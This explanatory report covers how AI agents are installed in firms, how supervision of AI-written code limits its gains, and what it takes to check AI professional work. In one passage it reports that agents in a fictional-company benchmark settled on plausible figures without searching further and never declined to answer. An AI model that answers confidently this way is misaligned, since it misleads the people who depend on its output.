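A model that learns quickly on the job still needs access to the company's rules and records. An insurer, for example, keeps its rules in a manual, a claims database and the memories of a few senior staff, and it has to decide which records a model may open. Access matters most for agents, which are models that act through software, for instance by looking up a policy or issuing a payment. In 2026, the largest AI suppliers began spending heavily on engineers who work inside customers' firms to install agents.

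### What the suppliers announced

The industry calls engineers who install AI agents in companies forward deployed engineers. According to *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026), they arrive after the customer signs a contract, write software inside the customer's own systems, and stay until the product is in use. Nazarova runs Evil Martians, a software firm that rents out such engineers. Four large suppliers set up organisations for this work between May and July 2026.

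| Supplier | New organisation | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with investment firms | Services company for mid-sized firms | about $1.5 billion | not stated |
| OpenAI, with 19 partners | Deployment Company | over $4 billion | about 150 at first, hundreds by July |
| Amazon Web Services | Forward Deployed Engineering | $1 billion | "thousands" |
| Microsoft | Frontier Company | $2.5 billion | 6,000 |

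Most of these figures come from the suppliers' own announcements. The exceptions are Anthropic's $1.5 billion, which Fortune (2026) took from The Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI's later headcount, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

The suppliers give similar reasons. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) says that community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems lack the staff to install advanced AI, and that the work takes "deep familiarity with how each business runs". OpenAI (2026) expects the next stage of business AI to depend on how well firms can use it. Microsoft says customers also want measurable results and protection for their own know-how. All four presumably also hope that customers with working agents will buy more AI.

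The $9 billion total is a poor measure of what installation costs. OpenAI will use part of its money to buy other firms, starting with Tomoro, a consultancy that supplied its first 150 engineers. Amazon's billion also covers marketing funds, credits and money for partners, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Frontier Company looks like a makeover of Microsoft's existing consulting units, that its 6,000 people include salespeople, and that the money may not be new. Even at face value, the total is less than Anthropic alone spent on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

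The job title "forward deployed engineer" can also mislead. The data company Palantir coined it in 2011 by renaming engineers it already had. *AWS Star Caylent's FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Caylent, a consultancy that works with Amazon and Anthropic, has about 125 forward deployed engineers and plans to retrain another 200 of its existing staff. Nazarova counted more than 7,300 such jobs advertised by American employers in the first nine months of 2026, but some of these were probably consulting jobs under a new name.

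Amazon plans to send each customer five or six engineers for about 45 days, according to Quartz (2026). At $40,000 a month per engineer, the rate for outside engineers in the bakery example, that would cost $300,000 to $360,000. Amazon charges a fixed price instead of billing by the hour, so customers may pay more or less.

A thousand engineers in teams of that size could complete about 1,500 engagements a year. The four suppliers have together announced roughly 10,000 engineers. OpenAI has more than a million business customers, and if one in ten of them wanted a single agent installed, 10,000 engineers would need almost seven years to do it. Consultancies and customers' own staff also install agents, so total capacity is larger, but a shortage of installers could plausibly slow the spread of AI during a three-year takeoff.

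### What the engineers do

Some tasks need no installation. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), an index of how far AI could speed up different occupations, separates tasks where an agent alone can halve the working time from tasks where it must first be connected to company systems. An agent can halve the time it takes to draft a general letter without such a connection, but it needs one to pull up live customer records for a support worker. Without one, it can only help the worker with wording.

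For a claims agent, the engineers would start with the data. The same customer may be J. Smith in the policy system and Jane Smith in the payment system, and somebody has to match the two records before the agent can work out what she should receive. This can take longer than the rest of the work. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched an agent for fans. Lorica looked at installations mostly outside the technology industry and warns that most of the published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

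The engineers then write connectors, the programs through which the agent reads a policy or issues a payment. The customer may restrict where these programs can run. Nazarova gives the example of a security team that allows only Amazon's cloud, so somebody has to make the product work there.

Setting permissions is awkward because one agent may serve the whole firm. It should show a customer's medical records to a claims manager but withhold them from a receptionist who asks the same question. In *The Deployment Wall*, Costa (2026) cites evidence that most corporate connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, the shared login that identifies the user across a firm's software. Costa installs AI for a technology services firm, so he has an interest in describing the job as difficult.

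The engineers also have to agree with the customer on what counts as a working agent. OpenAI's engineers write tests with the customer, and the agent goes into use when it passes them. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, keeps testing after launch. Its staff check a sample of conversations and turn each mistake into a test for the next version.

Finally, the customer decides where a person must approve the agent's work. An insurer might let an agent pay claims under $500 and send the rest to a handler. Lorica reports that the bank DBS uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, which lenders use to decide on loans, but people are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica also reports that the ride-hailing company Lyft routes sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people without scripting every step the agent takes.

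The model can be a small part of the work of installing an agent. A team at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, built an agent that searches clinical notes for immune-related side effects of treatment. The team spent less than a fifth of its effort on the model and its instructions, and the rest on implementation work that included connecting data, validating results and setting up governance. Kate Kellogg, a researcher at MIT, expects that a "lighter touch" might be enough in other industries, such as retail, according to MIT Sloan.

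### Two installations from start to use

Preparation at Duke Energy, an American electricity utility, began years before the agents were introduced. To plan its grid, Duke has to run hundreds of millions of calculations of how power would flow, which took about six weeks on its own computers. In November 2022, Amazon (2022) announced that the two companies were developing cloud software to do this in 15 minutes or less. Just over a year into the partnership, Duke was running these calculations in the cloud, according to the energy news site Latitude Media. It also moved dozens of planning applications there.

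Duke and Amazon later built agents for interconnection studies, which determine whether the grid can safely connect a new power plant or large customer. The agents run many simulations at once and check the results against regulatory standards. Latitude Media reported that after more than three years of joint work, a study, including preparation, took hours instead of months. Duke's engineers still review the results and make the decisions.

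Counting all three years as time spent installing agents would be unfair, because the faster simulations were useful without them. But a utility that still runs everything on its own computers might have to do much of the same work before installing agents. If that work counts as set-up, the task fails Davidson's test, which requires that organisations could finish the necessary changes within a year. The next agent at Duke could pass easily, because the cloud software is already in place.

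Morgan Stanley's case gives a clearer measure of a single installation. The bank was OpenAI's first large corporate customer to use GPT-4, a model from 2023, and wanted an assistant to find research reports for its financial advisers. The technical part worked within six to eight weeks, according to ZenML, a software company that publishes case studies. Four more months of piloting, testing and refinement followed before advisers trusted the assistant enough to use it. Adoption reached 98 per cent, according to a second ZenML summary of the OpenAI team's work.

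According to OpenAI, advisers and engineers graded the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence as part of the testing, and the team revised its instructions in response. The team later added tests of translation for clients who spoke other languages.

The technical work therefore took between a quarter and a third of the time. Six engineers (the team size is a guess) working on the project throughout at $40,000 a month each would have cost between $1.3 million and $1.4 million, not counting the advisers' hours. Engineers could build the same assistant faster today, because the methods for connecting a model to a library of documents have since become standard. The advisers might also accept it sooner now that they are used to AI, though a bank would still want to test an assistant before using it with clients.

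Some costs continue for as long as an agent is in use. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an agent that works inside a hospital's electronic health records (EHR). Its developers collect clinicians' feedback, monitor the software and track its cost. When they find a problem, engineers fix it and test the fix in another controlled experiment.

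### What agents miss without a firm's context

An agent with access to all of a company's records may still fail to identify which are reliable. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a fictional financial technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. Agents accessed the records through simulated versions of ordinary business software.

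One question was how large a discount the company owed a customer for poor service. The contract record showed 0 per cent, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points for each month in which the customer reported an urgent problem, up to 15. The customer had reported urgent problems in four different months, so the right answer was 15 per cent, and an agent that looked only at the contract record would get it wrong.

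When the rules for an answer were written down and the agents could run code, the four strongest of the six models each answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly. On eight questions with hidden facts, like the promised discount, the best agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, was right in 18 of 24 attempts. Four of the six models were right in at most 6.

On two of the eight questions, 12 agents gave only one correct answer in 72 attempts. For one of these questions, the agent had to work out which of several renewal offers a customer had signed, and the only clue was which offer had still been valid on the day of signing. The agents with the two best models searched less on these two questions than on any of the others, and they never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues think these agents probably found a plausible figure and stopped searching.

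The researchers work for Eon, which developed the test. They used only one fictional company and did not measure how well people would do. The missing facts were the kind an employee picks up in the first few weeks, so writing them down might take little work. Finding out which facts to write down could be harder, because staff who have always known which record to trust may not think to mention it.

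Real firms report similar obstacles. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a study of 12 companies, found that confidentiality rules limited what information could leave a company's premises, so some companies had to run smaller models on their own machines, which were less capable than the large cloud models. In four of the companies, the gap between what AI could do in experiments and what staff used in their daily work was particularly clear. Companies trusted human evaluation more than any other check, but it was also a bottleneck. Twelve companies are too few to show how common these problems are.

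Costa cites a much gloomier result from MIT's Project NANDA. In 2025 researchers there concluded from interviews, surveys and 300 deployments that about 95 per cent of firms' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. Costa blames installation rather than the models. He describes six stages that a project must pass through, from choosing a model to producing a financial result, and argues that losing a moderate share of projects at each stage is enough to explain the low success rate.

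If 60 per cent of projects survive each of the six stages, about 5 per cent survive all of them (0.6⁶), but if 80 per cent survive each stage, the result is 26 per cent. Costa acknowledges that his rates are illustrative, so the calculation can't show that these stages caused the failures. A pilot could also be useful without measurably affecting profit, for instance if it saves a few employees ten minutes a day.

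### Moving an agent to a second task or a second firm

An insurer that already has a claims agent can add one for fraud and reuse the login system, the connection to customer records and the software that logs what agents do. Several companies in Lorica's survey have built shared platforms for this purpose. The research company Wood Mackenzie did so after finding that 88 per cent of its AI prototypes had never reached widespread use. At MRH Trowe, a financial services firm, about 400 employees gained access to such a platform in its first month, at a reported cost of roughly $14 each, which probably excludes the cost of building the platform.

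Once a company has a platform, people who know the work can build some agents themselves. An operations executive at Grand Isle Shipyard with no background in computing built about 20 agents for fleet safety and compliance. AGCO, which makes agricultural equipment, has several hundred agents in use and about 2,000 employees in its community of AI builders. Later agents therefore seem to need far less engineering than the first one, at least when the tasks are simple. At Lyft, experts in customer support write the instructions for simple cases, but technical staff still handle the complicated ones.

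A firm can also reuse its written rules and procedures. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes how the internet company Yahoo rewrote its internal rules and procedures for programming agents as 87 short modules on subjects such as security and deployment. Of these, 79 apply to the whole organisation and 8 to a single team. Yahoo could also load them into a second AI programming assistant, so they were not tied to one product. But all 87 are for software development, so the share Yahoo could reuse for an unrelated task, such as accounting, is probably much lower than 79 in 87.

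Information about a particular task is harder to reuse. At one of the companies in *Agentic AI in Industry*, a system for searching several sources at once gave better results, but somebody still had to define its scope in advance for each new context. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that clinicians at one hospital used Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patients' records, in ways that varied more by professional role than by stage of care or type of data. Instructions that suit surgeons may therefore need rewriting for nurses, even when both look at the same patient. The Scout team also came to see training as part of the product instead of something to finish beforehand.

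When a supplier installs a claims agent at a second insurer, it already knows how to build one and what usually goes wrong, but the second insurer has different records, permissions and staff. If both insurers use the same claims software, the supplier can reuse the connector. It can also reuse the general form of the tests, but not the right answers, which depend on each insurer's policies.

Suppliers are trying to reuse as much work as they can from one project to the next. OpenAI's job advertisement *Platform Engineering Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes a team that helps turn work for individual customers into "repeatable patterns, and durable products". The investment firms behind OpenAI's Deployment Company sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, many of which presumably need the same kinds of agent. Amazon expects each project to make a customer's next one easier,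 partly because its engineers leave behind an organised map of the customer's data for later agents to use.

The research firm Gartner, which sells advice to companies choosing a supplier, is less optimistic. It predicts that through 2028, fewer than 20 per cent of these engagements will turn a shared customer need into a feature of the supplier's main product (Gibson, 2026, *Three-phase solution to avoid agentic AI FDE catastrophe*).

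Confidentiality also limits reuse between firms. Microsoft promises not to use customers' data and know-how to train models in ways that would erode those customers' advantage over competitors. An insurer would welcome that promise, but it may prevent engineers from using the most useful lessons from its claims department at other insurers.

### Can AI do its own installing?

Much of the installation work is programming, reading and sorting records, which AI already does well. Lorica reports that the company Lovelace has used AI to cut some data preparation from months to days, including matching records across systems. Amazon says its engineers have cut whole installations by the same amount by using agents to build agents. But Amazon also plans for engagements of about 45 days, so its claim may cover only the time to build the agents, not the time the customer needs.

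An agent can also learn what is in a firm's records faster than a new employee can. If the calls in Gruenbaum and colleagues' test lasted ten minutes each, a person would need about 15 weeks of full-time work to listen to all of them. Claude Fable 5.1, in one of its two set-ups, answered correctly in all 12 attempts at questions where the clue was a remark on a call.

The same model also worked out unstated rules from an old report, but it failed every time on the two questions where little more than dates showed which record was right. A new employee who found several renewal offers would probably ask a colleague which one the customer had signed. The agents had nobody to ask, so the test doesn't show whether they would have learned to ask. If they did learn, they could pick up what staff know without an engineer to write it down, though staff would still spend time answering.

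Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree that better AI will remove most of the delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so a more capable model would not by itself refute them. If an AI system had built Morgan Stanley's assistant overnight, it would have saved six to eight weeks, but not the four months that advisers took to trust the assistant.

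AI could shorten some of those four months too. It could write more tests, find mistakes sooner and explain its answers better, which might win the advisers over more quickly. It is much less clear how AI would speed up a decision about who may see medical records. An agent can draft the rules, but the insurer is responsible for them, and its security staff would be unwise to let an agent approve its own access.

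The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of an installation is work and how much is waiting for people to decide. Only about a fifth of the effort on the hospital agent went on the model. AI could eventually do a lot of the rest if it was mostly data preparation and testing, but better models will help less if it was mostly meetings, training and approval. It was evidently a mixture, and the proportions probably differ between a hospital and a shop.

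Suppliers' spending on engineers fits either view. Suppliers evidently expect many customers to need help now, and think the help is worth paying for or will bring in other business. Neely (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*, sets out the case that the need is temporary and that engineers will solve the early problems until standard products take over. Neely, who advises companies on technology, warns buyers not to pay as though standard products had already taken over.

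Gartner forecasts that by 2028, 70 per cent of large firms will abandon agents that suppliers' engineers built for them, because the agents will cost too much and the firms will be unable to develop them further on their own. CIO Dive reports advice that customers should ask whether they can maintain the agents themselves or will "pay a premium fee forever". The forecast concerns a practice that most suppliers have only just begun on this scale, and some firms may drop an agent because they have found a better one.

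A one-time cost for each agent can also look like a lasting cost for the firm. Suppose an insurer has 200 tasks that agents could do, installs agents for ten of them a year, and never has to modify an agent after installing it. It will still need engineers for 20 years. If AI helps them install agents for 50 tasks a year, they will finish in four years, but the insurer may well spend more on installation in each of those years than it did before.

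## Reviewing code written by AI

Engineers install a programming agent once, but someone has to review its code for as long as it keeps producing it. Researchers have measured this supervision more closely in software than in any other field, because programmers keep their code on platforms that record every change, who reviewed it and how long it waited for review.

### From request to release

Suppose an insurer's claims program pays $3,000 for a carpet when the policy allows only $2,000. A claims handler reports the fault, and a manager decides it is worth fixing. A programmer or an agent edits the code and saves the edits in small bundles called commits. When the fix is ready, its author opens a pull request, a request for colleagues to accept the change. Automatic tests usually run at this point. A second programmer then reads the change, may ask for corrections, and approves it. The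 team merges it into the main version of the program and later publishes that version, with other changes, as a release.

Agents can write a fix in minutes and open the pull request themselves, but in most teams people still choose what to fix, read the change and decide when to release it. Jarmak notes that in large organisations reviewers' time was scarce even before agents began to write code.

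### The 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known experiment on how AI affects programmers' speed between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects, whose code anyone can read, averaged 1.1 million lines.

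Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take. For almost all of the 246 tasks, the equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40 per cent.

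Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for the AI and reading its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. They spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its code, and 4 per cent waiting for it.

Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's code accounted for only part of the slowdown. A task that took two hours without AI would take about 143 minutes with it, including 13 minutes of this work. Without those 13 minutes, the task would still take about ten minutes longer than without AI. Becker and colleagues think the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects contributed to the slowdown, since the AI lacked much of that knowledge. They warn that the result might not hold for new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

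### Why later trials are harder to interpret

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, but the plausible range was from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less time, with a plausible range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

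These figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

Suppose a programmer has four equally long tasks, and AI would save 10 per cent of the time on three of them and 90 per cent on the fourth. The average saving is 30 per cent, but if the programmer keeps the fourth task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10 per cent. Lowering pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have made people choosier. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data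 were very weak evidence of how much. It began redesigning the study.

Other methods give larger estimates of the speedup from AI. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 sessions from January 2026 in which seven of its technical staff worked with the agent Claude Code. An AI judge estimated how long the same work would have taken without AI, which implied that the staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the true speedup.

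In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive chart of little value. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own estimate of the time AI saved on OpenAI's Codex software. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

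### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. Conditions were unusually favourable because the company placed no limit on spending on AI tools.

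It reached the target after ten months. The average active programmer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the programmers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

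To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each programmer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain, since two other methods put the average increase after adoption at only 14 and 18 per cent.

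Adopting the tools raised output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even within one company, then, AI labour may lose most of its advantage on older code.

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more active programmers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many pull requests. The table scales the company's figures to 100 pull requests before the order.

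| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month while silently approving twice as many. Reviewers may read code carefully and approve it without commenting, and the data do not show how long anyone spent.

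If the company had still required written comments on 39 per cent of pull requests, as before, the 65 commented reviews in the table would have allowed for about 167 pull requests. The other 143 would have had to wait, and adding more AI programmers would only have lengthened the queue. The company avoided this limit by relaxing its standard of review.

Even so, AI-written pull requests took about 15 per cent longer to get a first human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same person in the same month, and 20 per cent longer to get from that review to the final decision. Before volume surged, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with written comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests recovered, but only because fewer of them went through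 the slower review with written comments.

The company's spending on Claude Code reached $856 per programmer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. Nineteen minutes of reading by an engineer who earns $60 an hour also costs $19.

### What reverted changes miss

Quality did not obviously suffer. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. He and colleagues also found that in the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the extra bug fixes came from programmers being more active rather than from worse code.

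This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts reflect only some kinds of mistake. Suppose an AI-written change makes the claims program pay $2,000 for carpets even under a new policy that allows $3,000. The number of reverts stays the same if nobody notices, and a programmer who does notice will probably correct the line in a new pull request instead of undoing the original. Code that works but is hard to modify may cause no trouble for years. The share of reverts can also fall while their number rises, if the number of other pull requests grows faster. That happened here. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per programmer were up 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold.

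Review also teaches programmers about one another's code. If an agent writes a change and no colleague reads it, the company may have nobody who understands it when it fails. Counting reverts and bug fixes within a week would not reveal this loss of knowledge.

### From more code to more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow the effect of AI beyond the pull request to the finished release. They combine public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools, in a sample of more than 100,000 programmers.

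Demirer and colleagues matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Programmers from the same year would have made a poor comparison because many were probably using AI privately. They then measured how much more the adopters' output had changed by 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
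|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents edit files while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents take a whole task and return a pull request. Together, the three increase commits by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent.

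People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison for Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 per cent increase in commits. Even if busy periods caused all of that increase, most of the 109 per cent increase for interactive agents would remain. The estimates for releases are less reliable because they cover only the minority of programmers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption.

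A team may need months of use before AI is fully useful. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the gain reached 100% only after about nine months, perhaps because people had practised or because the models had improved. Among the earliest Claude Code users in Demirer and colleagues' data, the gain levelled off for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that better models were the cause. If so, a team that starts today can expect most of the benefit quickly, but if practice matters more, every newly assigned team will need months to reach it.

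### How a human stage limits the one before it

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on what the previous one supplies. As in GATE, the more negative ρ is, the less a larger supply can make up for a lack of human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3.

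With these values, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 43 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 59 per cent. The gain shrinks at each later stage, so after all five steps from lines of code to releases, unlimited code yields about 9 per cent more releases. At GATE's default ρ of −0.65, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output more than eightfold. GATE's ρ describes tasks across the whole economy, not stages of one process, but the comparison shows how strongly the result depends on ρ.

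The fit is rough, since Demirer and colleagues fitted two values to five results and assumed every stage works the same way. They also held human effort fixed, although a programmer who writes less code has more time to review it. Interactive agents did better than the formula predicts at the middle stages, probably because they also help people prepare commits and pull requests. The upper limit of 59 per cent therefore changes as AI takes over later stages.

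### Is review really the bottleneck?

The same pattern could have other causes. AI may write longer code for the same job, which would inflate the number of lines but not the number of pull requests or releases. Programmers might also make more, smaller commits, but the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

A fixed release schedule is harder to rule out. A team that publishes on the first of every month can double the improvements in each release without publishing more often, so counting releases would not show the increase. Delay may also matter, since the effect on releases built up gradually and the study followed programmers for only 30 weeks.

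Coordination is another possible bottleneck. In the model, human effort includes discussion and design decisions as well as review, and Demirer and colleagues have no record of the hours spent on each. The data from He and colleagues' company show more precisely where the delay occurred. AI-written changes took about 3 per cent less time than others before the pull request opened, but the extra time they spent waiting for reviewers and in review was many times the time saved. Review was a bottleneck at that company, at least, though the data cannot show what happened between merging and release.

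Users may not want more software. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings by then rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Either many of the new apps are poor or people are slow to find good ones, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Faster review would not help in either case. But app stores do not cover software that firms write for their own use, and an insurer with a long list of overdue repairs to its claims program still needs more code.

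### AI as the reviewer

If AI can write code, it may also be able to review it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested this on 1,800 pull requests that had introduced bugs. Programmers later found and fixed each bug, some during the original review and others after merging. The AI reviewers saw the code as it stood at the time and weren't told that it contained a bug. They succeeded if one of their five most serious comments identified the bug.

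The best reviewer, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from July 2026, found 71.9 per cent of the bugs in 1,000 pull requests from public projects. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had found 47.7 per cent. Newer models may well miss fewer bugs.

Opus 5 found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 per cent of those that surfaced only after merging. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and human reviewers catch half of them, a rate chosen only for illustration. Opus 5 would then catch about 40 of the 50 bugs that people caught and 32 of the 50 that they missed, for a total of 72. People and Opus 5 together would catch 82. In this example, a company that replaced its human reviewers with Opus 5 would let fewer bugs through than before, but more than if it used both. The test leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed.

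Performance was up to 25.5 per cent worse on the other 800 pull requests, which came from one large company's private code. More of the bugs there could not be recognised without knowing other parts of the system. AI reviewers were also sometimes misled by the description of a change, and they seldom ran the code to check. Instructions encouraging them to explore more improved results by up to 5.8 per cent and cost 10 per cent more. Using several agents together improved results by 4.7 per cent but cost more than five times as much.

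It is less clear that AI review saves people time. The test counts the bugs that AI finds but not its false alarms, which people have to read and dismiss. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert programmers given AI reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. A study of 4,335 pull requests found that programmers acted on many of the AI's comments, but that pull requests took longer to close on average. The AI reviewers in these studies were probably weaker than the best ones now.

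A more recent survey and interview study, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), found that only 1 per cent of respondents had no experience of AI review. Most used AI to help understand changes, and 89 per cent checked whether AI's comments on pull requests were valid. The results do not support the idea that AI review clears the backlog. The interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they already have too much to read, so it could shorten each review and still leave a backlog.

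AI review can save more time if people stop reading some changes, as He and colleagues' company allowed for about a third of its pull requests. The safest ones to skip are small and self-contained, because AI reviewers are weakest on large changes and on bugs that involve distant parts of a program. But small changes are also the quickest for people to read. If half of pull requests take two minutes each to review and the other half take 20, handing all the short ones to AI halves the number people have to read but saves only 9 per cent of their reviewing time.

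## Checking professional work done by AI

Automatic tests reject a lot of faulty code before any programmer reads it. So does a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Reports, spreadsheets and legal drafts have no real equivalent to these checks. A contract with a missing clause opens on the screen just like a complete one, so somebody who knows contracts has to notice the gap.

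### OpenAI's comparison with professionals

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI timed the checking of professional work done by AI when they built *GDPval*, a test of AI on such work. They started from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5 per cent of American gross domestic product, and chose 44 occupations within them that mostly involve computer work and have the largest total pay. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished product a professional made in response. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

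For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71 per cent of the time, so a report that satisfies one manager may not satisfy another. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from AI, for example because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

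The best model in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model for which Patwardhan and colleagues had cost figures, had a win rate of 39 per cent.

### From 90 times as fast to 1.12 times

Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models did these tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. It added that these figures cover only the models' running time and price, not the human work that a real firm would need.

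Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens when a firm includes that work. In their simplest case, a person gives the task to AI, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time AI takes, R is the time the review takes, H is the time the person needs to do the task alone, and *w* is the share of AI's products that the person accepts. The same formula works for cost.

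The experts needed 404 minutes on average, which cost $361 at typical wages. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast and 474 times as cheap, so it took about 4.5 minutes and cost about 76 cents. Reviewing a product took 109 minutes and cost $86. With *w* at 0.39, the results are

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

The person therefore finishes 1.12 times as fast as without AI, at about 15% lower cost. Reviewing the AI's work takes 24 times as long as the AI takes to produce it, and redoing the failures takes even longer than the review. If GPT-5 had been instant and free, the person would still have finished only 1.14 times as fast as without AI.

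A more reliable model helps much more than a faster one. The table holds review time and GPT-5's speed and price constant, and varies only the share of work that the person accepts.

| Share accepted | Expected time | Speed advantage | Cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| 60% | 275 minutes | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 194 minutes | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 | 4.2 |

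If somebody still reviews everything, even a model that never fails is only 3.6 times as fast as the expert. Using AI wastes time unless people accept at least 28 per cent of its work, so the older GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5 per cent, would have made the experts slower.

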